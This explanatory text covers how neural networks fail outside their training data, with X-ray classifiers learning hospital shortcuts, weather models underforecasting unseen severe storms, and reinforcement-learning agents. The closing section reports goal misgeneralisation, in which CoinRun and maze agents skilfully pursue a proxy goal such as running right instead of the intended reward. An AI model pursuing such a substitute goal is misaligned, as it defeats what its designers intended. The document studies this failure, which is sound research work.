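The network trained on data from both hospitals scored 0.815 in Indiana, higher than either of the others, although the margin of error was wide. Combining the data may have produced a slightly better classifier, but a buyer who saw the score of 0.931 would have expected it to do much better there.

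### Recognising the hospital

The network could gain from this only if it could tell the hospitals apart. Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital, and it was correct for 99.95% of the NIH test images, 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai and 95.6% of those from Indiana. One clue was the metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right, because its style and position varied by hospital. Covering the token would not have been enough, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each sufficient to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence. Differences in scanner settings, image processing or file compression could leave traces across a whole image.

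Within Mount Sinai, a network also separated images from inpatient wards and the emergency department without error in 6,254 test images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's files stored the colours inverted. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards, at 41.1% compared with 32.8% in the emergency department, so even a classifier built for one hospital could improve its score by recognising the scanner.

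To test whether differences in pneumonia rates between the hospitals caused the inflated scores, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC on the two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
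| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the rates were equal, recognising the hospital didn't help predict pneumonia, and the network did almost as well in Indiana as on the two training hospitals. As the rates moved apart, the score on the training hospitals rose and the score in Indiana tended to fall. Choosing the network with the highest score on the training hospitals would have meant choosing the one with the lowest score in Indiana. The Indiana scores have margins of error of about 0.09 either way, so the differences among them may partly be chance, but the gap between the training-hospital and Indiana scores was statistically significant in all four sets with unequal rates.

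### Why training rewards a shortcut

A small example shows how this comes about. Suppose half the patients at hospital A have a disease. A finding in the lungs, f, is +1 when it suggests disease and −1 when it does not, and it is right for 80% of patients at every hospital. A scanner marker, m, also takes the values +1 and −1. It agrees with the diagnosis 95% of the time at hospital A, perhaps because the sickest patients go to one particular machine, but only 50% of the time at hospital B. Given the diagnosis, the finding and the marker are independent. The classifier computes

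s = w₁f + w₂m

and turns the score into a probability of disease, 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). Its loss for each patient is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct diagnosis.

Training on hospital A starts with both weights at zero. Averaged over the patients, the slope of the loss is −½ × (0.80 − 0.20) = −0.30 for w₁ and −½ × (0.95 − 0.05) = −0.45 for w₂, so the first step of gradient descent raises the marker's weight 1.5 times as much as the finding's. The weights settle at w₁ = ln(0.80/0.20) ≈ 1.39 and w₂ = ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94. Because w₂ is larger, the marker decides the answer whenever it disagrees with the finding.

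| Features used | Accuracy at A | Average loss at A | Accuracy at B | Average loss at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding only | 80% | 0.50 | 80% | 0.50 |
| Marker only | 95% | 0.20 | 50% | 1.52 |
| Both | 95% | 0.16 | 50% | 1.16 |

Using both features gives the lowest average loss at hospital A, so training produces a classifier that uses both, and it also does well on a test sample from A. At hospital B, the classifier does no better than chance. It still detects the lung finding, which is as reliable as it was at A, but the marker always outweighs it. Its loss of 1.16 is worse than the 0.69 it would get by giving every patient a probability of 50%, because many of its wrong answers are confident.

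In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this a structural failure, because no classifier can reach the lowest average loss without using the misleading feature. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink was informative because it recorded a doctor's opinion, but it would be missing if the classifier examined the lesion before a doctor did.

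In an equal mixture of images from A and B, the marker agrees with the diagnosis 72.5% of the time, so training on the mixture lowers the marker's weight to 0.97 and the lung finding determines the prediction. But a network that can recognise the hospital can do better on the mixture by using the marker at A and ignoring it at B. Its predictions at a third hospital then depend on whether the images there look more like A's or B's.

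### COVID-19 classifiers trained on separate sources

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays with very high accuracy. Few X-rays of patients with COVID-19 were available, so developers often took all their positive images from one source and all their negatives from another. In those datasets, any consistent difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

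DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, recreated this situation with two datasets. The first combined 408 COVID-positive X-rays, collected from scientific articles and websites, with the 112,120 NIH images as negatives. The second came from the region of Valencia in Spain and had 1,596 positive images from several hospitals and 96,270 negative images from a single hospital. They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both. AUC was above 0.99 on held-out images from the same dataset, but only between 0.70 and 0.76 on the other dataset. DeGrave and colleagues had expected the Spanish data to produce fewer shortcuts because its images came from one region, but networks trained on it also performed much worse on the other dataset.

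There are two other possible explanations for the gap in performance. One is that large networks are more prone to shortcuts, but much simpler models showed the same gap. The other is that the two datasets defined the disease differently. Images in scientific articles tend to show visible signs of COVID-19, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive when the lungs look normal. But the gap remained when a Spanish image counted as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

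To find the shortcuts, DeGrave and colleagues made saliency maps, which highlight the pixels with the most influence on a network's answer. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also left-right markers, arrows, the edges of the image and the position of the shoulders. Such maps can be misleading, so the researchers also edited the images. They swapped the markers on one positive and one negative X-ray. The negative patient's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. The positive patient's fell only from 99.995% to 98.8%, so the marker was not the sole basis for the answer. Both changes were much larger than those from swapping random patches of the same size.

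DeGrave and colleagues also trained a second kind of network to alter negative X-rays until they looked like positive ones. It changed markers and borders, but it also made the lungs cloudier, as COVID-19 does. The training data therefore contained real signs of disease. The classifiers learned them alongside easier clues, much as the classifier in the example learned both the finding and the marker.

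These systems probably did little harm to patients. The Allen School (2021), the University of Washington department where the three researchers worked, said that at least one of them, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, possibly only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use was rare or nonexistent, because doctors normally diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

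D'Amour and colleagues found that two networks trained in the same way often make different mistakes, whereas a structural failure should cause both to make the same ones. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that have equally good test scores but behave differently on other data.

Suppose that the lung finding and the marker in the earlier example always agree at hospital A. The slope of the loss is then the same for both weights, so every training step changes them by the same amount and their difference stays constant. A classifier that starts with weights of 1 and 0 might finish at 2 and 1, while one that starts at 0 and 1 finishes at 1 and 2. Both give a score of 3 or −3 to every patient at hospital A, so no test there can tell them apart. At a hospital where the marker contradicts the finding, the first classifier's predictions match the finding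 and the second's match the marker, so the predictions there depend on the random starting weights.

D'Amour and colleagues looked for this effect in a system that detects diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage, in photographs of the retina. They fine-tuned the same network ten times, changing only the random starting weights used for fine-tuning. The ten versions had similar AUCs on ordinary test images, but their AUCs varied significantly more on images from a camera type absent from the training data. Two of the versions gave almost equally reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types, but the reliability of their probabilities clearly differed for the fifth. The test on the new camera type used only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the ordinary test, but D'Amour and colleagues calculated that the smaller sample did not account for the extra variation.

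The results for a classifier of skin conditions were weaker. Accuracy for some skin types varied between ten versions of the network, but for most types chance could explain the variation. The effect was clearest in photographs, where there were more networks to compare. Among 50 versions of one ImageNet classifier, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points on ordinary test images and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones.

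The distinction affects how an engineer can repair the network. In a structural failure, dropping the shortcut lowers the internal test score, which fell from 95% to 80% in the example. In an underspecified problem, a network that avoids the shortcut can score just as well as one that uses it, so the engineer needs extra information, such as images from another camera, to choose the right network.

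### Failure without a misleading correlation

Both explanations so far involve a feature that predicts the diagnosis in the training data. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Contamination*, proved that networks can also fail because of background features that have no relation to the label. In their model, other features always predict the label, but a network trained by gradient descent learns the background features too, and makes errors when they change.

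The cause is the ReLU unit, which is off when its weighted sum is negative. Suppose each X-ray has two features. The first is a lung finding, which is +1 for sick patients and −1 for healthy ones. The second is the brightness of the background, which is 0.5 for everyone. Consider a unit that raises the network's score for disease. While the network is still learning, each sick patient who turns the unit on adds a multiple of the image's features to its weights, and each healthy patient who turns it on subtracts one. If both kinds of patient turn it on, the total change is proportional to

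(1, 0.5) − (−1, 0.5) = (2, 0)

and the brightness cancels out. But units soon specialise. If only sick patients turn this one on, the change is proportional to (1, 0.5), so its weight on brightness grows although brightness says nothing about the disease.

With final weights of 1 and 0.5, the unit's sum is 1.25 for a sick patient and −0.75 for a healthy one, so it separates them correctly. If a new scanner produces a brightness of −2, the sum for a sick patient is 1 − 1 = 0. The unit then outputs 0 for every patient and no longer carries information about the lungs. A shift this large in one feature is unlikely, but real images have many background features, and small shifts in all of them can add up. Zhang and colleagues proved that the background features cancel in a network without ReLU or a similar non-linear step.

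The proof covers networks with two layers and two classes, so Zhang and colleagues also ran experiments on larger ones. They trained new networks to reproduce the internal representations of CLIP and other robust models, using only a standard training set. The new networks did about as well as the models they copied on familiar images, but on five shifted versions of ImageNet their effective robustness was only about halfway between that of ordinary classifiers and that of the copied models. Zhang and colleagues concluded that good features are hard to learn even when a network receives them directly.

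Coverage could also explain this result, because the new networks were trained only on CLIP's responses to photographs. Zhang and colleagues dismissed this explanation because CLIP stays robust when the training images closest to the test images are removed, but removing whole styles reduces its robustness far more, as the previous section described.

If feature contamination affects X-ray classifiers, equalising disease rates between hospitals would not be enough, because a difference in brightness or contrast could cause errors even if it didn't predict disease. When Zech and colleagues balanced their training set, the network scored 0.739 on the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana, which is some evidence against a large effect. The Indiana data included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so a small effect is still possible.

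### Learning only what holds across hospitals

If a marker predicts disease at one hospital and not at another, an engineer with data from both can look for features whose meaning stays the same. The best-known version of this idea comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), by Martin Arjovsky and colleagues. It divides a classifier into two parts. The first, Φ, turns an image into a set of features, and the second, w, turns the features into a diagnosis. Each hospital is an environment, e, and Rᵉ is the average loss there. The objective is

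minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w,

on the condition that, in every training environment, no other w would give a lower loss with the same Φ

where w ∘ Φ means applying Φ first and then w. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) calls a classifier that meets this condition an invariant predictor.

In the example, the best weight for the marker is 2.94 at hospital A and 0 at hospital B. No single w is best at both, so Φ has to leave the marker out. The best weight for the lung finding is 1.39 at both hospitals, so Φ keeps it. The resulting classifier is 80% accurate at every hospital, including those that supplied no data, as long as the finding means the same thing there. Leaving out the marker lowers accuracy at hospital A by 15 points. Reweighting the patients would not have the same effect, because it changes how much each hospital counts regardless of whether a feature means the same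 thing in both.

Arjovsky and colleagues proved that an invariant predictor stays invariant in new environments under certain conditions. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) summarises these as requiring both parts of the classifier to be linear and the training environments to be sufficiently diverse. Neural networks do not meet the linearity condition. The exact objective is also generally infeasible to solve, because checking the condition on w means solving a separate training problem for every hospital. In practice, engineers replace this condition with a penalty that grows when a small change to w would reduce the loss at one of the hospitals.

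The requirement for diverse training environments is also hard to meet. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that the method can fail when there are too few training environments for the number of features that vary between them. Suppose two markers agree with the diagnosis 90% and 80% of the time at the first hospital, and 80% and 90% at the second. The number of markers that suggest disease has the same relationship to the diagnosis at both hospitals. A count of two means the odds of disease are 9 × 4 = 36 to 1, and a count of one means they are even. The count therefore satisfies the method's condition, and the method keeps it because it lowers the total loss.

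A classifier that uses the lung finding and this sum is right for about 93% of patients at both training hospitals. At a hospital where the markers are unrelated to the disease, it is right for 65%, whereas a classifier that used only the finding would still be right for 80%. Data from a third hospital, where the markers agreed with the diagnosis 90% and 50% of the time, would reveal the problem, because the odds of disease when both markers suggest it would then be 9 to 1. But more markers would mean more combinations to rule out, and an engineer rarely knows how many such markers an X-ray contains.

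The COVID-19 datasets are a harder case because each source contained only one diagnosis, so researchers could not compare what a feature meant at different sources. DeGrave and colleagues point out that this also rules out a popular group of methods that train a network to ignore the source of an image. With only one diagnosis per source, a network that ignores the source also has to ignore the diagnosis.

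### Comparisons with ordinary training

Many other methods pursue the same goal. Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, who co-wrote the invariant risk minimisation paper, compared a range of them in a test suite called DomainBed. They found that ordinary training, which minimises the average loss over all the data, did as well when they tuned it carefully. A new method can easily look better than it is if its developers tune it more carefully than they tune the method they compare it with.

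WILDS, a collection of datasets from practical applications, includes a task called Camelyon17, in which a network learns to recognise tumour tissue in microscope slides from some hospitals and is then tested on slides from another. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, so the slides vary in colour even when the tissue is alike. According to Zhang and colleagues, neither Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz nor WILDS found any method that did significantly better than ordinary training in a fair comparison.

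Underspecification may also be why Camelyon17 was one of the exceptions to accuracy on the line, since networks with equal scores at the training hospitals can have very different scores at a new hospital.

These results do not refute the idea of learning stable features. They concern particular methods that only approximate their objective, and the proofs already show that training on data from a few hospitals may not be enough. But a hospital has little reason to expect better accuracy from a classifier just because its developer used such a method. Training on broader data has the best record, as the gains from CLIP showed for photographs.

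### Checking the data and the classifier

Adding more images does not always help, as the combined NIH and Mount Sinai data showed, so some researchers look for shortcuts in a dataset before training on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, published in 2023, describes networks that can each detect only one kind of difference between images, such as sharpness or contrast. If one of these networks can separate a dataset's positive images from its negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. The paper reports sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but neither shortcut in three collections curated by medical professionals.

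One of those three was the Spanish source of positive images that DeGrave and colleagues used. The two results are compatible because the negative images came from a different collection, which created new differences between positive and negative images, and because the shortcuts DeGrave and colleagues found included markers and positioning as well as image quality. Combining a clean collection with another can therefore make the data misleading.

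A 2025 tool called AutoQC, described in *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, automates more of this work. It standardises large collections of X-rays, summarises their contents and suggests which images a person should review. Developers can then correct an imbalance or train the network to disregard it. Because AutoQC examines images and not finished classifiers, it cannot establish that the gap between hospitals has narrowed. To establish that, developers need to test the classifier on patients from hospitals that supplied no training data. Zech and colleagues recommend running such tests at a variety of sites under real working conditions.

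A good result at a new hospital can be misleading if the shortcut exists there too. DeGrave and colleagues found that patients' positioning differed between positive and negative images in a similar way in both of their datasets, so shortcuts may also explain some of the accuracy that remained on the new dataset. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest tube. Many X-rays labelled as showing a collapsed lung also show the tube, and a network may learn to look for the tube because it is easier to see. The network could then score well at every hospital that uses this treatment but miss a collapsed lung in a newly arrived emergency patient who has no tube yet.

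## Weather models trained without severe hurricanes

Weather records give the date and strength of every major storm, so researchers can delete the strongest storms, train a network on the rest, and ask it to forecast a storm as strong as those they deleted.

### Two ways of forecasting

A physics-based weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid and uses equations for motion, heat and moisture to compute how the air at each point will change. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a leading example, HRES. According to *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), HRES has grid points about 9 km apart and 137 levels from the ground up.

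A neural weather model learns the change from past records instead. One called FourCastNet takes in 20 variables, such as wind and pressure, on a grid of about a million points, and predicts the same variables six hours later:

x(t + 6 hours) = M(x(t), θ)

where x is the state of the atmosphere, M is the network and θ its weights. To forecast five days ahead, the program feeds each prediction back in as the next input, 20 times in all. The training examples come from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, which combines observations with a physics-based model. Training is expensive, but a trained neural model runs 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than a physics-based one.

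### Removing the strongest storms

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) used FourCastNet for this test in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record. Hurricanes and typhoons are tropical cyclones, which are stronger when the pressure at their centre is lower. The researchers took the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015 and deleted every snapshot in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed nearly all storms of Categories 3 to 5, the three strongest, and a quarter of the training data.

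A network trained on less data might do worse for that reason alone. As a control, Sun and colleagues made a second training set of the same size by deleting snapshots at random while keeping all the severe storms. They trained five networks on each of the two reduced sets and five on the full data, using different random starting weights. Each network took about a week to train on four GPUs.

The test used 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. The researchers counted a storm as Category 5 if its pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. They ran each network from 51 slightly different starting conditions per storm, which gave 255 forecasts of each storm for each training set.

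Hurricane Lee (2023) reached 960 hPa in ERA5, according to a SIAM News article by Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues. Almost all the forecasts from the full and control networks fell below 970 hPa, though about a day late. The networks trained without severe storms all predicted that Lee would weaken at first, and none of their forecasts fell below 980 hPa in five days. They predicted a Category 3 storm at most.

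The other storms followed the same pattern. When a forecast started while the storm was still weak, the networks trained without severe storms predicted some strengthening on the first day, which slowed sharply near 988 hPa, the limit of their tropical training data. When a forecast started after the storm had passed that limit, they predicted that it would weaken. This is closer to the drift towards familiar outputs than to the straight-line extrapolation of ReLU networks. A few forecasts did reach 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable and was about to break down.

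The networks therefore erred in the dangerous direction, and nothing in the forecast indicated a problem. Ordinary test scores would not have revealed the error either, because all three kinds of network did about equally well on global weather, Category 1 and 2 storms, and the paths of the severe storms. Those paths depend mostly on large-scale winds that are not rare. The control networks matched those trained on all the data on Category 5 storms, so the smaller amount of data did not cause the error.

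### New in place, familiar in kind

Sun and colleagues also trained networks on data with severe storms removed from only one ocean basin, either the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic. These networks predicted strengthening for every Category 5 storm in that basin, and many of their forecasts had pressures well below 970 hPa. They were less accurate than networks trained on the full data, perhaps because they had fewer severe storms to learn from, but they did about as well for three of the 13 Western Pacific storms.

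In both experiments, the training data contained no severe cyclones in the basin. In one, the network had learned how severe cyclones behave from other oceans, so a severe cyclone in the basin was new only in its location. In the other, it had no severe tropical cyclones to learn from anywhere. Sun and colleagues found the transfer between oceans surprising, because the inputs implicitly reveal the location. It probably occurred because FourCastNet, a type of transformer, applies many of the same weights everywhere on the map, much as the convolutional network in the copying experiment applied the same weight to every digit.

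Examples of low pressure alone were not enough for this transfer. Storms outside the tropics often fall below 988 hPa, and the training data still contained thousands of such snapshots. But those storms draw their energy from temperature differences between air masses, whereas tropical cyclones draw it from heat released by condensing water. In the tropics, very low pressure nearly always comes with very strong wind, while farther from the equator it often does not. The training data therefore covered the pressure values of a severe tropical cyclone but not the way one develops.

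Other events fit this distinction. The neural model GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024 well, possibly because similar storms had occurred in other regions. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather, another neural model, predicted the paths of tropical cyclones better than physics-based models overall but did poorly on rare sudden turns, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023.

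Sun and colleagues chose FourCastNet partly because it is older and takes less computing power to train than most comparable models. They expect the same failure in newer models because those learn in the same way, but they tested only one model and one kind of weather.

### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

When a model takes too much computing power to retrain, researchers can look for recent events more extreme than any in its training period. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues did this for heat, cold and wind in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026). They defined a record as the highest or lowest value at each land grid point for each calendar month from 1979 to 2017. The weather in 2020 broke heat records 162,751 times, cold records 32,991 times and wind records 53,345 times.

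Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and another neural model, Fuxi, forecast temperature more accurately than HRES at most ranges. These two models and Pangu-Weather also forecast wind more accurately than HRES at nearly all ranges. But HRES was more accurate than all three for record-breaking heat, cold and wind at almost every range, and its advantage was largest for forecasts a few days ahead or less. The results for 2018 were similar.

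The neural models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if the forecasts were loosely capped near the old record. For example, a model that never predicts more than an old record of 40 °C is 1 degree too low on a 41 °C day and 4 degrees too low on a 44 °C day. HRES had a much smaller bias of this kind. Zhang and colleagues concluded that neural models cannot extrapolate well, whereas physical equations still apply in conditions that have never occurred.

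The results were better for milder extremes. *GraphCast* (2022), the paper that introduced the model, tested it on the hottest 2% of conditions for each place and time of year. The model's forecasts beat those from HRES at five and ten days ahead, but not at 12 hours.

### Forecasting an average or one possible outcome

Training to minimise squared error may be another cause of the low forecasts. Suppose the record at some place is 40 °C, and tomorrow's temperature has a 10% chance of being 42 °C and a 90% chance of being 35 °C. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average, 0.1 × 42 + 0.9 × 35 = 35.7 °C. A network trained this way should therefore forecast no record, even if its estimates of the chances are exactly right. HRES computes one possible future, so it may forecast either 35 °C or 42 °C.

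Scoring forecasts only on record-breaking days also rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who predicted 42 °C every day would be exactly right on all the record days and 7 degrees too high on the rest. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the problem and ran checks that also counted false alarms, and HRES still did better.

*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined the problem in forecasts for 2022. Zhang also led the earlier study. The table gives the share of actual records that each model missed and the share of its predicted records that were false alarms.

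| Model | Heat: missed | Heat: false alarms | Cold: missed | Cold: false alarms | Wind: missed | Wind: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 47% | 65% | 49% | 46% | 62% | 62% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 94% | 43% | 96% | 76% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 70% | 37% | 91% | 68% |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 65% | 22% | 90% | 36% |

HRES missed the fewest records of every kind, but about two thirds of the heat records it predicted did not happen. The neural model Aurora missed more records but had far fewer false alarms. HRES generally came first when Biegert and colleagues scored only the records that occurred, but it came last at longer ranges under a score that can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. After the bias in each model's forecasts was separated out, all the forecasts carried roughly the same amount of information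 about extremes, though Pangu-Weather's carried the least. The better choice of model depends on the user, since a city that can cheaply open cooling centres may prefer false alarms to misses, while one that has to evacuate a coast may not.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that together indicate how likely each outcome is. This avoids comparing averages with single outcomes. In 2022, between 39% and 45% of heat records over land were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, depending on how far ahead the forecasts were made. The figures were 9–17% for the neural ensemble WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for another, WeatherGen. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's probabilities for heat records also scored 24% better than ECMWF's,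 and WeatherGen's scored 21% better.

A standard statistical correction closed part of this gap by reducing the physics-based ensemble's misses to 9–16%, although its probabilities remained less accurate than those of the neural models. Zhang and colleagues had expected neural ensembles to have the same trouble with records as other neural models, but this now looks wrong for heat. Wessel and colleagues did not test cold or wind, and the single neural forecasts missed the most records for wind.

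Neural models can also forecast severe storms. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested neural ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones and found that the two operational ones outperformed ECMWF's ensemble by a larger margin near cyclones than over the globe as a whole. In *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, Lowry (2026) describes Google DeepMind's model as the leading one for hurricane forecasting.

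These successes do not contradict the removal experiment, because models trained on the usual historical data saw plenty of severe storms. A local record is also a weaker test of extrapolation than it seems, because the model may have seen similar conditions elsewhere or in another season. A record April temperature in one town may be normal there in July, or normal in April in a warmer region. The tendency to forecast averages cannot explain the removal result either, because Sun and colleagues trained every network to minimise the same loss, and those with severe storms in their data predicted Category 5 storms fairly well.

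### Simulated extremes

Reweighting cannot help with storms that are absent from the training data, but physics-based models could generate the missing examples. This can take a lot of computation, because a model may have to simulate centuries of weather to produce one extreme storm. Rare-event sampling reduces the computation by stopping simulations that are heading for ordinary weather and making slightly altered copies of those heading for an extreme. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) combines a physics-based climate model with a fast neural one for this purpose.

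Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, start from a real storm instead. Without changing the model, they use gradient descent to adjust a forecast's starting conditions until it produces the storm they want. Small changes turned Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, into a storm with a path like Hurricane Sandy's and a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. Hakim and Agrawal suggest using such storms as training data, among other uses, but the storms are only as realistic as the model that produced them.

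Zhang and colleagues cite FourCastNet as evidence for this repair, because it forecast severe cyclones much better when its training data included them. But those were historical storms from ERA5, so the comparison shows that the network can learn from severe storms but doesn't test whether simulated ones would work as well. Sun and colleagues also warn that inserting an artificial storm into otherwise realistic global weather data could lead to unphysical forecasts.

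Changing how models are trained may help, even without adding storms to the training data. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) compared neural models on two heatwaves and two cold spells. How much they underestimated the extremes depended more on training strategy than on the type of network. ECMWF's neural model had almost none of this bias in the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave, though the models did worse on the cold spells.

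### Physical constraints and hybrid models

Another proposal is to penalise a network during training when its forecasts violate a physical law. In a tropical cyclone, above the layer of air slowed by the surface, the inward push of the pressure roughly balances the outward forces on the rotating air:

g × ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Here Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r the distance from the storm's centre, V the wind speed, g the acceleration due to gravity and f a number that depends on the Earth's rotation and the storm's latitude. For a wind of 50 metres per second 50 km from the centre, at about 20 degrees latitude, the right-hand side is 0.05 + 0.0025 = 0.0525. Dividing by g, which is 9.8, gives a slope of about 0.0054, so the surface should rise by 5.4 metres for every kilometre away from the centre.

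Sun and colleagues found that FourCastNet's forecasts broke this rule within about 200 km of the storm's centre. But networks trained on the full data broke it about as badly as those trained without severe storms, and still forecast Category 5 storms far better. Breaking the rule was therefore not the main reason the networks failed on unseen storms, though enforcing it might make the forecasts more realistic.

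Hybrid models, including NeuralGCM, keep the physical equations and use neural networks for only part of the calculation, such as processes too small for the grid. The main argument for this design is that the equations would still apply in a storm stronger than any on record. But the neural part could still receive unfamiliar inputs, and its errors would feed back into the rest of the calculation. In 2025 Sun and colleagues considered it an open question whether hybrids do better on unseen storms, and said nobody should assume so without a rigorous test. Zhang and colleagues recommend running physics-based and neural models side by side in the meantime.

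### Few extremes to test on

Any repair is hard to check because the events it is meant for are rare. The removal experiment had 20 test storms. The record comparisons covered only 2018, 2020 and 2022, and they contain far fewer independent events than record-breaking values, because a single heatwave can break records at thousands of neighbouring grid points.

Sun and colleagues suggest a test that avoids the shortage of severe storms. Researchers would run a physics-based climate model for hundreds of simulated years, train a neural model on a short stretch of the output, and check whether the neural model produces the right number of extremes over the whole period. The simulation would supply as many severe storms as the test needs. However, a neural model that passed would have matched the simulated atmosphere, which may differ most from the real one in its rarest storms.

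## Game-playing agents in situations missing from training

The networks trained without severe hurricanes got the strongest storms wrong. A game-playing network can fail differently, playing as skilfully as before but no longer doing what its designers wanted. In reinforcement learning, the system that chooses actions is called an agent, and its learned rule for choosing them is called a policy.

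### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 automatically generated levels. The agents got 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else, and the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. In the test levels, the coin was in a random place that the character could reach. The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin.

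An agent that runs to the end will pick up some coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and measured how often this happens. Their trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, while a crude program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done better only because it was better at staying alive. In one level it ran past the coin and kept jumping against the right-hand wall, with the coin in view behind it.

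When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to a random place in just 2% of the training levels, agents missed it much less often, and larger shares helped more. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues found that an agent trained with coins spread over the last 20% of each level also collected coins elsewhere in the level.

In a maze game, an agent drawn as a mouse learned to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner. When the cheese was somewhere else, the agent still went to that corner. Varying the cheese's position within a small area around the corner during training helped only a little, and the agent continued to rely on the location until that area was quite large.

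### Goal misgeneralisation and loss of skill

Langosco and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralisation. In a new environment, the agent still acts capably but earns little reward because it appears to pursue something other than the reward its designers chose. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from a failure of capability, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible. In conference slides, they illustrate a failure of capability with a CoinRun agent whose view of the game has the wrong contrast. Goal misgeneralisation may be the more dangerous of the two, because a skilled agent can reach harmful outcomes that a clumsy one would reach only by accident.

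Their formal definition compares two explanations of the path, τ, that an agent takes. Under one, the agent is pursuing some reward, and p_agt(τ) is the probability of the path averaged over many possible rewards. Under the other, the agent is a "device" with fixed reactions to whatever is in front of it, and p_dev(τ) is the average over many such devices. Goal misgeneralisation means that the reward is low and that, on average,

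p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

On a 20 × 20 grid, this method gave a probability of 0.9999 that paths leading efficiently to the wrong square were goal-directed, and 0.07 for paths that mostly wandered at random. However, the researchers produced these paths with rules they wrote themselves, not with trained networks. The calculation also quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

### Rewards that fit two goals

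In every CoinRun training level, getting the coin and reaching the end earned the same points, so playing more of those levels could not favour one goal over the other. Marcus's even numbers had the same defect, and in both cases what the network learned depended on inductive bias. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour substitute goals that use simpler features or that the agent achieves more often than the intended goal. Moving right is plausibly simpler than finding a coin on the screen, just as a scanner marker can be an easier clue than a change in the lungs.

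In another maze, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When researchers then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it chose colour over shape, going to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training rewards were the same whether the agent followed colour or shape, so this was a failure only if the designers wanted it to seek lines.

Placing the coin at random in 2% of the levels can be enough for training to favour a policy that always gets the coin over one that always runs right. If the second policy gets a randomly placed coin 55.5% of the time, like Armstrong and colleagues' crude program, it averages 10 × (0.98 + 0.02 × 0.555) = 9.91 points, while the first averages 10. The difference is under 1%, but training can now improve the score by steering the agent towards the coin.

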